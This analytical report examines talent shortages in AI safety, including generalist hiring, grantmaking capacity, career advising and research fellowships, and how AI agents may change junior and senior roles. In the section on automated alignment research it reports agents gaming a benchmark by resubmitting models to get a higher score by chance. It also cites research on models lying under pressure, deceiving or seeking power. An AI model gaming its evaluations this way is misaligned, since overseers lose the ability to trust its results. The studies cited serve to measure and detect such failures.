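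The claim that the field lacks founders has the weakest evidence. Zurek found only anecdotes and general reasoning, and knew of no incubator that had reported a shortage of promising applicants. She guesses that people start a few dozen AI safety organisations a year at most, and that perhaps only a few have much effect. A shortage is plausible because founders take on more risk than researchers without gaining much more pay or status. A lack of leaders could also be hard to see. When a director leaves and nobody suitable applies, a researcher may take over out of duty, so the post appears filled.

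### Hundreds of applicants, few suitable generalists

Many of these roles are for generalists, and some people in the field think generalists are harder to find than researchers. In April 2026 Kairos, which supports university AI safety groups, and Constellation, which runs a research centre in Berkeley, published *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists*. They wrote that a research job advert often attracts dozens of qualified people, but that one for a generalist may attract hundreds of applicants, of whom only zero to five meet the core requirements.

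The "core requirements" are general competence, strong mission alignment and a good knowledge of AI safety. Many applicants have one of these, but few have all three. In a hypothetical pool of 300 applicants to manage a fellowship, 60 could run it well once they knew the field, 20 of those 60 share the organisation's concerns about AI, and three of those 20 already know the field. An employer who insists on all three requirements has three candidates, but would have 20 if it were willing to teach AI safety to newcomers.

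Employers can usually hire experienced outsiders for finance, law and personnel, which people in the field call "hard ops". "Soft ops" jobs, such as running a programme or developing staff, require more knowledge of AI safety. One of the post's authors explained in a comment that a programme manager in a small organisation makes strategic decisions every week. Someone choosing mentors for a fellowship, for example, has to judge which research is worth doing.

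Generalists have few places to acquire this knowledge. Kairos and Constellation estimate that research fellowships will train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, while programmes for other kinds of work will train about 300. Aspiring researchers can move from an introductory course to a fellowship and then to a junior job, but aspiring generalists often have to run a university group and hope that someone notices them. Organisations are reluctant to give important posts to untested juniors, who have nowhere to prove themselves. Even among the students who run university groups, most want to become researchers. Zurek thinks this is partly because research pays better.

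Kairos and Constellation base the figure of zero to five on their own experience and on anecdotes from organisations they don't name. They had also talked to about 30 senior leaders in the previous six months. They used the post to announce the Generator Residency, their own three-month programme for generalists, so they had a reason to stress the gap.

One reader and the post's author disagreed about how long it takes to learn the field. The reader, who does similar work at a think tank covering dozens of subjects, thought a really good manager could learn enough about a new subject in two or three weeks. The author replied that in AI safety it can take months and often fails, because newcomers start with mistaken ideas about what matters. The author had also seen a few organisations hire outsiders successfully, and thought larger ones could do so more easily because their jobs are more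 specialised.

Zurek wrote that almost no pools of experienced field-builders exist outside the AI safety community. When a reader questioned this, she replied that such people exist but employers have no obvious place to look for them. Another commenter still disagreed, pointing to the environmental movement, where the Sierra Club alone has chapters in every American state. MATS's 2024 article also supports the reader's objection. In it, yams and colleagues wrote that the general job market had plenty of Amplifiers, and that organisations often succeeded in hiring ones with little previous exposure to AI safety.

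Nobody in these exchanges compared how well outsiders and insiders performed after, say, six months in the job. If outsiders do nearly as well by then, much of the shortage comes from how employers define the job, and employers could reduce it without waiting for new training programmes.

### Why AI tools might favour senior staff

Teichman's interviewees expected automation to increase the need for expertise, at least for the next few years. Some teams at the leading AI companies told him that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, and that they were starting to let AI agents build entire software features. Senior engineers got much more out of these agents than juniors did, because they could tell when the code was poorly designed and explain how to fix it. Juniors often accepted the code as it was, and colleagues later had to rewrite it.

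The interviewees concluded that the value of a researcher or engineer would depend less on carrying out a plan and more on choosing the plan and checking the result. Within two to five years, they expected demand for junior technical staff to fall and research taste, strategic judgement, people skills and the ability to direct AI systems to matter more.

If AI agents do the work of junior staff, there could be fewer senior staff later on, because fewer people will get the practice. Researchers learn which experiments are worth running partly by running many that aren't, and engineers learn to recognise bad designs by repairing their own. Suppose 100 juniors enter the field each year and 30 of them can supervise others after five years. If employers halve their junior hiring in 2027, they will save money and see no harm until 2032, when the number of new supervisors will drop from 30 a year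 to 15.

A future shortage of supervisors is not inevitable. A junior researcher with good AI agents can run far more experiments in a year than earlier juniors could, and may learn faster as a result. AI might also acquire the judgement that employers now want from senior staff. If companies build AGI by 2030, which 80,000 Hours thinks is plausible, a shortage of supervisors in 2032 may not matter much.

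### What AI agents could do by late 2026

Agents improved quickly after Teichman's interviews. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) covers tasks that the company's researchers gave to its agents. In October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

AI agents' success rate varied greatly between kinds of work. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reported that agents had a 79% success rate at monitoring training runs, which a team might otherwise give to a junior researcher, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model for its users. These coding tasks are closer to the work of the experienced engineers whom companies choose for safety implementation.

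These results suggest that the interviewees were right about which jobs would change first, but that the change may come sooner than the two to five years they forecast. The researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so the results don't show that agents can do 46% of a researcher's job. When an agent fails more than half the time, someone also has to find and fix the failures, which is easier for a person who already knows what a good result looks like.

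Agents can be expensive too. OpenAI found that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users reached about $23,000. Over 250 working days, the median comes to $600,000, more than the top of METR's salary range. A nonprofit might get by with much less, or receive free access as METR does. But one that tried to replace missing staff with agents on this scale would need much more money.

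In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner of Anthropic and Berkeley tested AI agents on safety research. They studied ten ways AI models misbehave, such as lying under pressure or agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. For each, they had five agents try to reduce the misbehaviour in a small model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour and received a score. It then posted the result for the other agents to see and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

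For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the computing power for its experiments, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

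The comparison favoured the agents, since the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which may have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. The result is still bad news for Iterators, whose main strength is trying many things quickly.

Another part of the experiment fits less well with what Teichman's interviewees expected. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from one of the researchers' ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two sets did about equally well, so an experienced person's suggestion about where to begin gave no measurable benefit on these problems.

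However, people had already done much of the difficult work by choosing problems with good tests and checking that the tests were sound. When the agents worked towards a single test, their methods didn't carry over to other tests. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues suggest that people should build the tests, leave agents to search for methods, and then refine the most promising ones. An organisation that worked this way would want fewer people to run experiments and more who could design tests that are hard to cheat.

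The agents may also affect the implementation jobs at AI companies. In an early trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours finding training data to correct the same ten problems in an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The retrained model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. The audit covered only those ten problems, so it doesn't show whether the agent could have replaced the rest of that training.

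### Can AI judge which research is worth doing?

Senior researchers often have to choose between projects before there are results to measure. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models could make such choices. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write safety research proposals and asked experienced researchers to rate them. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their ratings. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the raters were confident and saw a clear difference in quality.

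Another researcher would agree with the preferred choice an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points either way, so even Fable 5 was barely distinguishable from chance. Its agreement rose to 69% when the two proposals answered different questions. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

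This matters for research leads, Connectors and grantmakers, who all have to judge plans in advance. It supports the interviewees' view that human judgement will stay valuable for some time. But Baig and colleagues found that the researchers often disagreed with one another, and their agreement was only 53% before the discussions. The test measures whether a model shares experts' preferences, and nobody yet knows whether the preferred projects would have produced better research. Employers who hire for research taste have the same problem, because a candidate whose ideas they like may just think like them.

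Models do much better at choosing the next experiment within a project. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn compared Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 human experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran them. It used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task. Employers also count this skill as research taste, so the term may cover some abilities that AI already has and some it lacks.

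Senior staff will also have to check what agents produce. Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that much alignment research can't be reliably tested, and agents' work could look convincing while containing errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A company might then wrongly believe it had made a dangerous model safe. If they are right, reviewers who can find such errors will become more valuable as agents produce more research. Organisations that have too few senior staff to supervise juniors would need those same staff to review agents' work.

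There is much less evidence about jobs outside research. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that the median OpenAI employee in a legal role used AI to generate 13 times as much text and code in June 2026 as in November 2025. For the median researcher, the increase was more than fiftyfold. The amount of text and code may have grown much faster than the amount of useful work. The legal figure suggests that agents could relieve some of the pressure on hard ops, such as legal work, where organisations already find it easiest to hire.

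None of these experiments tested whether an agent could run a fellowship, lead an organisation or persuade a sceptical official. An agent can draft a policy memo, but Teichman's interviewees wanted people with experience inside government largely for their contacts and their ability to work with opponents.

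## Why do funders and advisers with money run short of staff?

Coefficient Giving has more money for AI safety than any other foundation, but its staff say they can't investigate enough grants to spend it well. Deciding who should receive a grant requires someone who knows the field, and funders have found few such people.

### What a grantmaker does

*What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) gives the fullest account of the job. Julian Hazell had just spent two and a half years on Coefficient Giving's AI governance team and was about to join a smaller funder.

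A grantmaker first has to work out what the field lacks by reading papers and internal memos, and by asking researchers, founders and other funders who is working on what. Coefficient Giving has made AI grants for a decade, but Hazell found that nobody there had looked closely at some important areas. A week or so of reading and conversations could turn up something worth funding.

When a proposal arrives, a grantmaker investigates whether to fund it and how generously. Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, the job description for a spring 2026 hiring round, calls this "a focused, practical research project". ("GCR" stands for global catastrophic risks.) In a biosecurity programme that year, applicants first sent up to 500 words, and Coefficient Giving expected a full investigation of the selected projects to take one to two months. The grantmaker then writes a recommendation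 for senior colleagues, who rarely have time to investigate the project themselves.

Grantmakers also change the plans they receive. They can ask an applicant to expand one part of a budget and cut another, suggest an extra hire, or hold back half the money until the group reaches a milestone. They can do the same at renewal, when they can see the group's results. About a third of Hazell's time went on work that involved no grant, such as introducing people to each other, training colleagues and writing about strategy.

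Grantmaking is reactive when it starts with somebody asking for money. Active grantmaking starts without a request, so the grantmaker first has to find a founder, and time spent on founders who say no doesn't lead to any grants.

Funders don't publish timesheets, but invented figures can show why Muehlhauser ranks active grantmaking as the most expensive in staff time per dollar.

| Imaginary grant | Size | Hours of work | Hours per $1 million |
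|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal for a successful group | $10 million | 40 | 4 |
| Application from a new group | $1 million | 60 | 60 |
| Small grant to one person | $40,000 | 6 | 150 |
| New organisation, including the search for a founder | $2 million | 500 | 250 |

Small grants also take a lot of time per dollar, because each one needs its own legal checks and paperwork. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, Coefficient Giving listed 226 AI safety grants in 2025, worth about $400 million, or about $1.8 million each on average. Manifund, an online funding platform, made 234 worth $6 million, an average of about $26,000.

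### How much money does each grantmaker handle?

In March 2026 Hazell estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide investigated and recommended AI safety grants. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. His estimate rose to 70 to 90 when he included programme leaders, advisers and people in similar jobs. He expected the field's grantmakers to direct more than $1 billion in 2026, which would be at least $17 million to $33 million for each of the 30 to 60 full-time equivalents.

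The bulletin's figures add up to about 110 full-time staff at 11 funders. The total appears to cover everyone who works on AI safety there, including people who don't investigate grants. Many of the figures are best guesses from public information.

| Funder | Expected AI safety giving in 2026 | Full-time staff | Dollars per staff member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | 70 | $14 million |
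| Longview Philanthropy | $350 million | 13 | $27 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | 2 | $125 million |
| Macroscopic | $100 million | 8 | $13 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $30 million | 8 | $4 million |

Coefficient Giving was on track to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, up from $351 million in 2025 and $168 million in 2024, according to its update *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It had separately given more than $150 million to biosecurity by the time of the update. This confirms Muehlhauser's account that the $1 billion was for AI alone, although Coefficient Giving's earlier post announcing the hiring round included catastrophic biological risks in that total. The "over $1 billion" that Berger (2026) reported for 2025 in *2025 Letter from the CEO* covers all the foundation's causes.

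Muehlhauser told applicants that a new AI grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in their first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. The job description gives an average of more than $10 million a year, but adds that many people move over $50 million in their first year. Muehlhauser's figure is believable for a busy team, since the technical AI safety team had three grantmakers in November 2025 and expected to give over $130 million that year, or about $43 million each, according to Coefficient Giving's *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety*.

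However, the amount of money moved is a poor measure of the work involved. In 2026 two grantmakers recommended a single renewal of $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Someone else might spend just as many months finding a founder for a $2 million project.

According to its advertisement, the technical team couldn't keep its request for proposals open, despite interest from researchers throughout the year, and had to "aggressively triage" the proposals it received. The AI governance team later closed its own request for proposals so that staff could work on active grantmaking. While at Coefficient Giving, Hazell regularly saw proposals rejected or left waiting because nobody had time to evaluate them, even though they might have deserved funding.

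### What does a year's delay cost?

Muehlhauser wrote that when a funder hires one fewer grantmaker, the millions that person would have granted usually stay in an account for another year. If $30 million earned 5% in that year, it would grow by $1.5 million. But $30 million could also employ 100 people on projects for a year, at $300,000 each, and the delay would make them start a year later.

The cost of delaying grants depends on how quickly the money becomes less useful. Suppose a funder expects powerful AI soon and thinks that a dollar spent next year will do 20% less good than one spent now. Delaying $30 million by a year then costs the equivalent of $6 million, or $4.5 million after interest. Starting pay for the technical grantmakers was between about $126,000 and $287,000, so hiring one to avoid the delay would be well worth the salary. If the loss were only 6% a year, the delay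 would cost $300,000 after interest, and the hire would barely pay for itself.

This calculation assumes that the new grantmaker's colleagues wouldn't have granted the money anyway, and that there are good projects to receive it. Readers of Muehlhauser's post questioned both assumptions.

### The dispute over the hiring appeal

Muehlhauser published his appeal on 13 May 2026, while Coefficient Giving was trying to hire at least ten grantmakers and senior generalists. It had extended the deadline by a week because too few people had applied. It eventually received over 1,500 applications, according to a rejection email that a commenter posted in June.

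The blogger Scott Alexander asked why any money should go unspent when he could name five organisations that could each use another $10 million: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. Muehlhauser wouldn't discuss particular groups, but he gave four reasons why a good one might lack money. It might want to rely less on Coefficient Giving. Its extra plans might be worthwhile but do too little good per dollar. It might have found a use for more money only after its last grant, or it might be waiting for staff to review it. Julia Wise, another commenter, added that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of the five, most of them within the past year.

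This reply is only partly right. A group that wants other funders, or whose plans don't meet the foundation's standard, would get no more money even if the foundation doubled its staff. Coefficient Giving also soon found that it could give much more to groups it already knew. Besides the Epoch AI renewal, two of its grantmakers recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research over two years.

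Alexander had also evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the investor Jaan Tallinn finances. The fund hires temporary evaluators, who investigate for a month or two before directing millions of dollars. Alexander argued that Coefficient Giving could copy this approach if it works, and that the fund should stop if it does harm. Muehlhauser answered that, as far as he knew, the fund's evaluators mostly respond to applications, while his new staff would spend much of their time on strategy and active grantmaking. He also sometimes had information that made him more doubtful about a grantee than the fund's evaluators were.

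He has a good case that temporary evaluators couldn't do the whole job, since a search for a founder may outlast their contracts. But they could presumably have handled some of the applications that Coefficient Giving stopped inviting when it closed its request for proposals.

Marcus Abramovitch calculated differently, dividing his estimate of 1,400 people in the field by about 50 grantmakers to get 28 people for each. If a typical organisation has ten staff, each grantmaker has only about three organisations to look after. Many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments and need no grants. The Coefficient Giving grantmaker "cb" replied that it would be better to compare the number of grantmakers with the number of people who could join the field if funded. Abramovitch wasn't persuaded, and thought plentiful money might be a reason for grantmakers to leave and do direct work.

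"cb" has the better argument about workload. $1 billion spread over 1,400 people is about $700,000 each, which is more than most of them cost to employ. Much of the new money therefore has to go to computing power or to people and organisations the field doesn't yet have. But the case for more grantmakers then depends heavily on whether they can create good new projects.

In July, Aaron Scher argued that the field had plenty of money but too few strong applicants, so an extra grantmaker would be valuable mainly if active grantmaking worked. He expected active grantmaking to be very hard and had seen no evidence that justified confidence in it. Another commenter, Buhl, who had done some incubator work, thought that a capable person usually achieves more by founding one organisation than by persuading others to found two.

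Muehlhauser reported "strong success" with active grantmaking but gave few details. Hazell's best-known example is the $250,000 that Coefficient Giving gave in 2019 to a student side project that became MATS. The grant shows the value of funding a project early, but the students had already started this one. Hazell wrote that many of the most impressive successes were too sensitive to describe, so outsiders cannot check them. More recent cases are public, including the $160 million that Coefficient Giving approved in 2026 for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, but it is too early to judge the results.

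Buhl also asked why the foundation didn't investigate grants less thoroughly instead of hiring more people. Hazell replied in June that funders were already investigating less thoroughly. Coefficient Giving has since described shorter investigations and fewer sign-offs per grant. A typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the main investigator. It took Coefficient Giving 12 days from its first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to approve $10 million for him to start an institute.

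The suggestion seems to have been good. In August 2026 Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. People hired through the spring round had little time to contribute, so faster procedures, larger grants and earlier hires probably explain most of the increase. The foundation still says staff time is its main constraint. It could also be making worse decisions, which might not become obvious for years. One commenter urged care because Coefficient Giving's past grant to OpenAI looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight.

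David T proposed using part-time outside reviewers, as funders in other fields routinely do, but Coefficient Giving did not reply. Reviewers could check a proposal's technical claims, though David T acknowledged that truly independent AI specialists might be hard to find. Reviewers would help less with active grantmaking, where someone has to find a founder before there is a proposal to review.

### Do grantmakers have to be senior?

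Alexander no longer urged suitable friends to answer appeals like Muehlhauser's, because he had seen organisations plead for staff and then turn away thousands of clever people. Hazell had told him that the real shortage was of "relatively senior" people, perhaps with six or more years of work experience. Alexander thought organisations should say so in their advertisements.

Muehlhauser disagreed with that description. Some jobs do need years of experience, but he named four people, including Hazell, whom his team had hired as generalists during or soon after their studies. All four had moved large sums within 18 months. Hazell then clarified that grantmakers don't need to be senior, but that senior people were much scarcer, partly because juniors need managers. In September, Jenna Parr pointed out that all four had attended Harvard or Oxford.

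Supervising a grantmaker takes time because a busy manager can't easily tell whether a recommendation is sound. A research group can review a junior's paper before publishing it, but a manager who doubts a grant may have to repeat part of the investigation. If a manager can spare 20 hours a week and each junior needs five hours of supervision, the team can take on only four juniors, however many good ones apply.

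Robi Rahman asked why Coefficient Giving didn't offer unfilled jobs to the runners-up. Muehlhauser said it sometimes did, but that hiring rounds often ended with too few people above its standard, which it kept high partly to protect managers' time. Rahman replied that Coefficient Giving should hire more managers. It has tried to, and in 2026 it recruited Caleb Watney to build a separate team for US AI policy, which took over most of that work from Muehlhauser. But experienced managers are among the hardest people to hire across the field.

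### The Long-Term Future Fund's part-time grantmakers

A funder can also have experts with other jobs evaluate applications part-time. The Long-Term Future Fund, which started in 2017, gave small grants to individuals and new projects. Its fund managers were mostly researchers and organisers who evaluated applications for three to ten hours a week. Asya Bergal (2023), who was stepping down as the fund's chair, explains in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* how this arrangement failed to keep up with demand, and accepts a fair share of the blame.

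| | 2020 | March 2022 to March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 211 | 878 |
| Grants | 34 | 263 |
| Money granted | $1.3 million | $9.1 million |

Bergal had let people apply to the fund at any time instead of in three rounds a year. This brought in projects that other funders missed, but it gave managers with other jobs a steady stream of deadlines. The 878 applications came to about 17 a week, so ten managers working five hours a week each would have had about three hours per application. The median applicant in 2022 and early 2023 waited 29 days for an answer, and a few waited far longer. The collapse of FTX sent the fund more applicants and made each decision harder.

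Adding evaluators didn't necessarily help, because Bergal gave a second opinion on most applications. Newer evaluators took more of her time, and if she didn't trust a colleague's summary, she felt she had to read the whole application. Hiring people she considered weaker therefore added work at the fund's slowest step. When Long-Term Future Fund staff advertised for a full-time chair, they similarly said they never seemed to have time to give regular, detailed feedback or to help grantees beyond funding them.

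Rebecca Kagan, a former fund manager, instead wanted the fund to hire people with more time and less expertise. In her experience, busy experts relied on their personal networks, so they readily funded people they knew and missed promising outsiders. They also struggled to evaluate ambitious new organisations. Bergal remained confident that less able managers would make worse grants, but she conceded that some other arrangement might be better overall. Unlike Kagan, Bergal had done the hiring, but both were generalising from a small group of colleagues.

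The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) closed it in 2026. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the fund's head, Caleb Parikh, doubted that "evaluator hours" were the largest obstacle to spending billions of dollars well. He thought the field more urgently needed people who could notice neglected ideas and act on them, and that full-time grantmakers were badly placed to do this because they spent too little time building organisations or doing technical work. The managers also had other promising projects, and their more unusual grants created legal difficulties for the charity that housed the fund.

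Parikh had no grantmaking jobs to fill, and so had less reason than Muehlhauser to stress a staff shortage, but was also justifying a decision to leave. Their views are closer than they first seem, because Muehlhauser expects active grantmakers to notice what the field is missing, which is the ability Parikh considers scarce. They disagree about whether people can develop it while making grants full-time.

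Two new ventures are now trying both approaches. EA Funds has started the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time head and plans to hire a second grantmaker. Its grants will typically be under $150,000, and it plans to publish its first report by the end of 2026. At Lightcone Commons, evaluators rank projects and each funder chooses whose rankings to follow. It expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million in its first round, and took over most of the old fund's applications where applicants agreed.

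### How many people can a career adviser help?

A grantmaker who is short of time can make larger grants, but a career adviser who talks to people one at a time has no similar option. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) reports that the number of people asking it for a conversation has grown about tenfold since 2020.

| | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications for advice | 909 | 5,663 | 9,444 |
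| Advising calls | 284 | 1,423 | 1,317 |
| Calls per 100 applications | 31 | 25 | 14 |

80,000 Hours expects an adviser to hold 10 to 12 calls a week, according to *Open position*, its job advertisement from May 2026. Over 45 working weeks, that would be 450 to 540 calls a year. According to its *Half-year update*, the team had four advisers at the start of 2026 and aimed for roughly 300 calls in three months. That target was lower, at about 300 calls a year for each adviser.

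Calls fill only part of an adviser's working day. Porteous, who runs the advising team, described a typical day as an hour of preparation, three hours of calls and an hour of following up with earlier advisees. The rest goes to hiring, other projects and learning. At 300 calls per adviser, 80,000 Hours would need about 31 advisers to speak once to everyone who applied in 2024, but its entire staff had only just reached 50.

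80,000 Hours therefore chooses whom to talk to. Applicants say which problems they consider most pressing and outline their career plans, and they receive a booking link only if the team thinks it can help. 80,000 Hours has raised its standard for accepting applicants, which cut the number of calls by about 20%. It has also begun offering calls to people who could contribute to AI safety soon, without waiting for them to apply. Even with more advisers, it would probably still turn some applicants away, because it wants to focus on the people it expects to have the most effect.

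Hiring, rather than money, seems to limit the growth of the 80,000 Hours advising team. In its 2025 review, the organisation wrote that staffing was the main bottleneck for advising and that it wasn't raising funds. An adviser has to know at least one field well enough for a specialist to take them seriously, and be able to handle a sensitive conversation about someone's future. Managers can't listen to every call, so they need to trust a new adviser's judgement early on. In late 2025 the team gave three candidates in-person assessments lasting several days, and by the time of its update it had signed one. In May 2026 it was looking for up to three more advisers, offering £105,000 to £125,000 in London.

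80,000 Hours has also tried to help people without a call. In late 2025 it launched a trial version of AdvisorBot, an AI tool that offers career advice, suggests jobs and helps people prepare for a conversation with an adviser. 80,000 Hours' job advertisement for advisers lists group formats as another possible experiment.

Its headhunters, who suggest candidates to employers, have automated more of their work. A search used to take two to five hours of human work, and with AI it could take as little as five minutes. But at the end of 2025 the team went back to focusing on searches in which a person works alongside the AI, because it thought a few excellent searches for the most important employers were worth more than many good ones. In a later hiring post, De Santis reported 187 searches for 79 organisations in one quarter. An AI system draws up a first list from over 16,000 candidates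 and a headhunter refines it. The service has helped place more than 40 people since 2025.

The job board reaches far more people. It published about 5,500 vacancies in 2024. Over two years, with the help of automation, 80,000 Hours more than halved the staff time needed to run the board and doubled clicks on vacancies. Its survey of 91 employers identified about 181 new placements, but also found that the board was sending employers more weak candidates than in 2024. Employers, many of them also short of staff, therefore had more applications to sort through.

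## How do they find people who care how advanced AI turns out?

People who take up AI safety often go through two or three programmes before getting a job. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Asya Bergal gives the example of Adam, who had thought from an early age that superintelligence would be frightening but didn't expect anyone to build it in his lifetime. At university he joined a Harvard AI Safety Team reading group, where he made most of his close friends. At one of the team's retreats he met Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research. He then applied to MATS, spent the fellowship at Redwood, took time off university to stay on, and still works there.

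Bergal published eight such histories, all of people whose work she considers valuable. In two of them, somebody gave a new student a book about existential risk. The other six people had already come across the ideas, or effective altruism, through friends or their own reading. In these cases the programmes mostly found people who were already interested, then gave them friends in the field and a way to get hired. She chose the examples to argue that such programmes work, so they don't show how often reading groups fail to lead to work in the field.

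Bergal now works on the team at Coefficient Giving that funds the recruiting and training of people to work on catastrophic risks, mostly from AI. The team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, and its largest grantees include MATS, BlueDot, Constellation, 80,000 Hours and many university groups. A recruit can therefore go from a first reading group to the end of a fellowship largely on one foundation's money. If that foundation decided to fund less recruiting, several of the routes below could shrink in the same year.

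### Student groups and introductory courses

University groups are usually small, and students run them in their spare time. Members read about AI risk together, go on retreats and meet people who work in the field. Gabe, another of Bergal's examples, began by talking about existential risk with seven to ten people over a weekly meal in a Harvard dining hall. He later directed the Harvard AI Safety Team and now works at OpenAI.

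According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a good student group can greatly increase the number of students who enter the field, but groups easily fall apart without strong organisers. Kairos tries to prevent this by giving groups money and advice, and by training and mentoring the students who run them through its Pathfinder Fellowship. It did this with only three employees until spring 2026.

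Student groups were also the most common answer when Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) asked people what had shaped their careers. In 2020 and again in 2023, it surveyed a few hundred people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. In 2023, 25% of the 329 respondents listed a university group among their four most important influences, 20% listed 80,000 Hours, and 12% listed effective altruism conferences. Only 2% listed MATS, which was then very new, so the results describe an older route into the field. Open Philanthropy was partly evaluating its own grants, and it couldn't hear from anyone whom a student group had put off.

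BlueDot teaches people who may have no such group nearby. 80,000 Hours reports that BlueDot, with a team of seven, has reached more than 7,000 people since 2021, and that nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time in AI safety. That would be a large share of a field of a few thousand people, but some of these people were already working in the field when they took a course. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists BlueDot courses on AGI strategy and on governing the most advanced AI.

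Engineers who want to do research can continue to ARENA, a four-to-five-week bootcamp in London. It teaches the technical skills that research fellowships look for and pays for travel, accommodation and meals. Applicants need to know Python and some university mathematics. ARENA publishes its whole curriculum, so anyone who doesn't get a place can work through it alone.

### Advice, job boards and personal introductions

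Someone who has finished a course still has to find an opening. 80,000 Hours offers career advice and a job board, and its headhunters suggest candidates to employers. Donors fund these services, so jobseekers pay nothing.

Many introductions are less formal. Max, who had worried about AI since high school, went to a retreat in California expecting to stay three days. Somebody there offered him a teaching assistant post on Redwood's machine-learning bootcamp, and he stayed six weeks. That led to an internship at Redwood, where he got to know Ajeya Cotra. She offered him a job when he graduated.

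Employers can ask for introductions more systematically. GovAI invites readers of its *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) to send details of anyone who might suit its fellowships. An employer can also offer a referral bonus of, say, $5,000 to whoever suggested the person it hires. It pays only if it makes a hire, so this is much cheaper than a long search, but it will sometimes pay for a candidate who would have applied anyway.

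Referrals also favour people who know someone in the field. Rebecca Kagan saw the same problem among grantmakers. An employer that fills most of its jobs with friends of its staff could easily conclude that there are no other suitable candidates.

### How a mentored fellowship works

People usually apply to a research fellowship to work with a particular mentor or on a project that a mentor has proposed. Fellows then spend two or three months on the project, often full-time, and write up the results. Most Pivotal fellows, for example, produce a paper or report of 10 to 20 pages.

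Mentors often work for organisations that are hiring. MATS has mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood, among others. A mentor who supervises a fellow for ten weeks learns far more about them than from an interview, and the fellow learns whether they like the work.

Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* reports that about 70% of recent fellows continued after the main programme on fully funded extensions of up to six months. MATS offers extensions of 6 to 12 months. Extensions give fellows an income while they finish their research and apply for jobs.

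The table gives the terms of four programmes, from Pivotal's advertisement and Larkin.

| Programme | Length | Stipend | Other support |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks | $1,250 a week | Housing, meals and $2,000 a week for computing |
| Astra | 5 months | $8,400 a month | A place at Constellation in Berkeley |
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks | £15,000 | Food, office space and travel |
| Pivotal | 9 weeks | £6,000 to £8,000 | £2,000 for accommodation, help with travel, and at least £2,500 for computing |

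Astra is for people moving into full-time AI safety work or starting an organisation, and it doesn't require experience in the field. SPAR, which Kairos runs, is remote, so participants don't have to move to Berkeley or London. GovAI's fellows work on AI governance, and in its winter fellowship, from January to April 2026, each did a research project under an expert's guidance.

AI companies pay for some fellowships. At Anthropic, one group of fellows studied "subliminal learning", in which one model picks up another's traits from seemingly unrelated data. They trained a model on number sequences from a "teacher" model that preferred owls, and the new model came to prefer owls too. Fellows at a company get access to its staff and tools, and the company can assess them before deciding whether to hire them.

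### What fellows learn

A fellow's training depends heavily on what mentors want to study. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), Garg collected the projects and mentors that MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp had publicly listed, and labelled each with its research themes. Garg, who had been applying for such fellowships with little success, treats each project as a bet by senior researchers on what the next generation should work on. One theme is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain an AI model's behaviour by studying its internal workings.

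SPAR listed 137 projects for spring 2026. In one, Dawn Song and Yiyou Sun of Berkeley wanted to find the internal signs that a model was about to deceive someone or seek power, so that a "circuit breaker" could stop it. Participants would learn to measure and alter what happens inside a model. Janika Schmitt of Sentinel Bio offered a project to inform the screening of synthetic DNA orders by studying how regulators handle comparable problems. That work requires reading regulations and interpreting evidence, but probably no machine learning.

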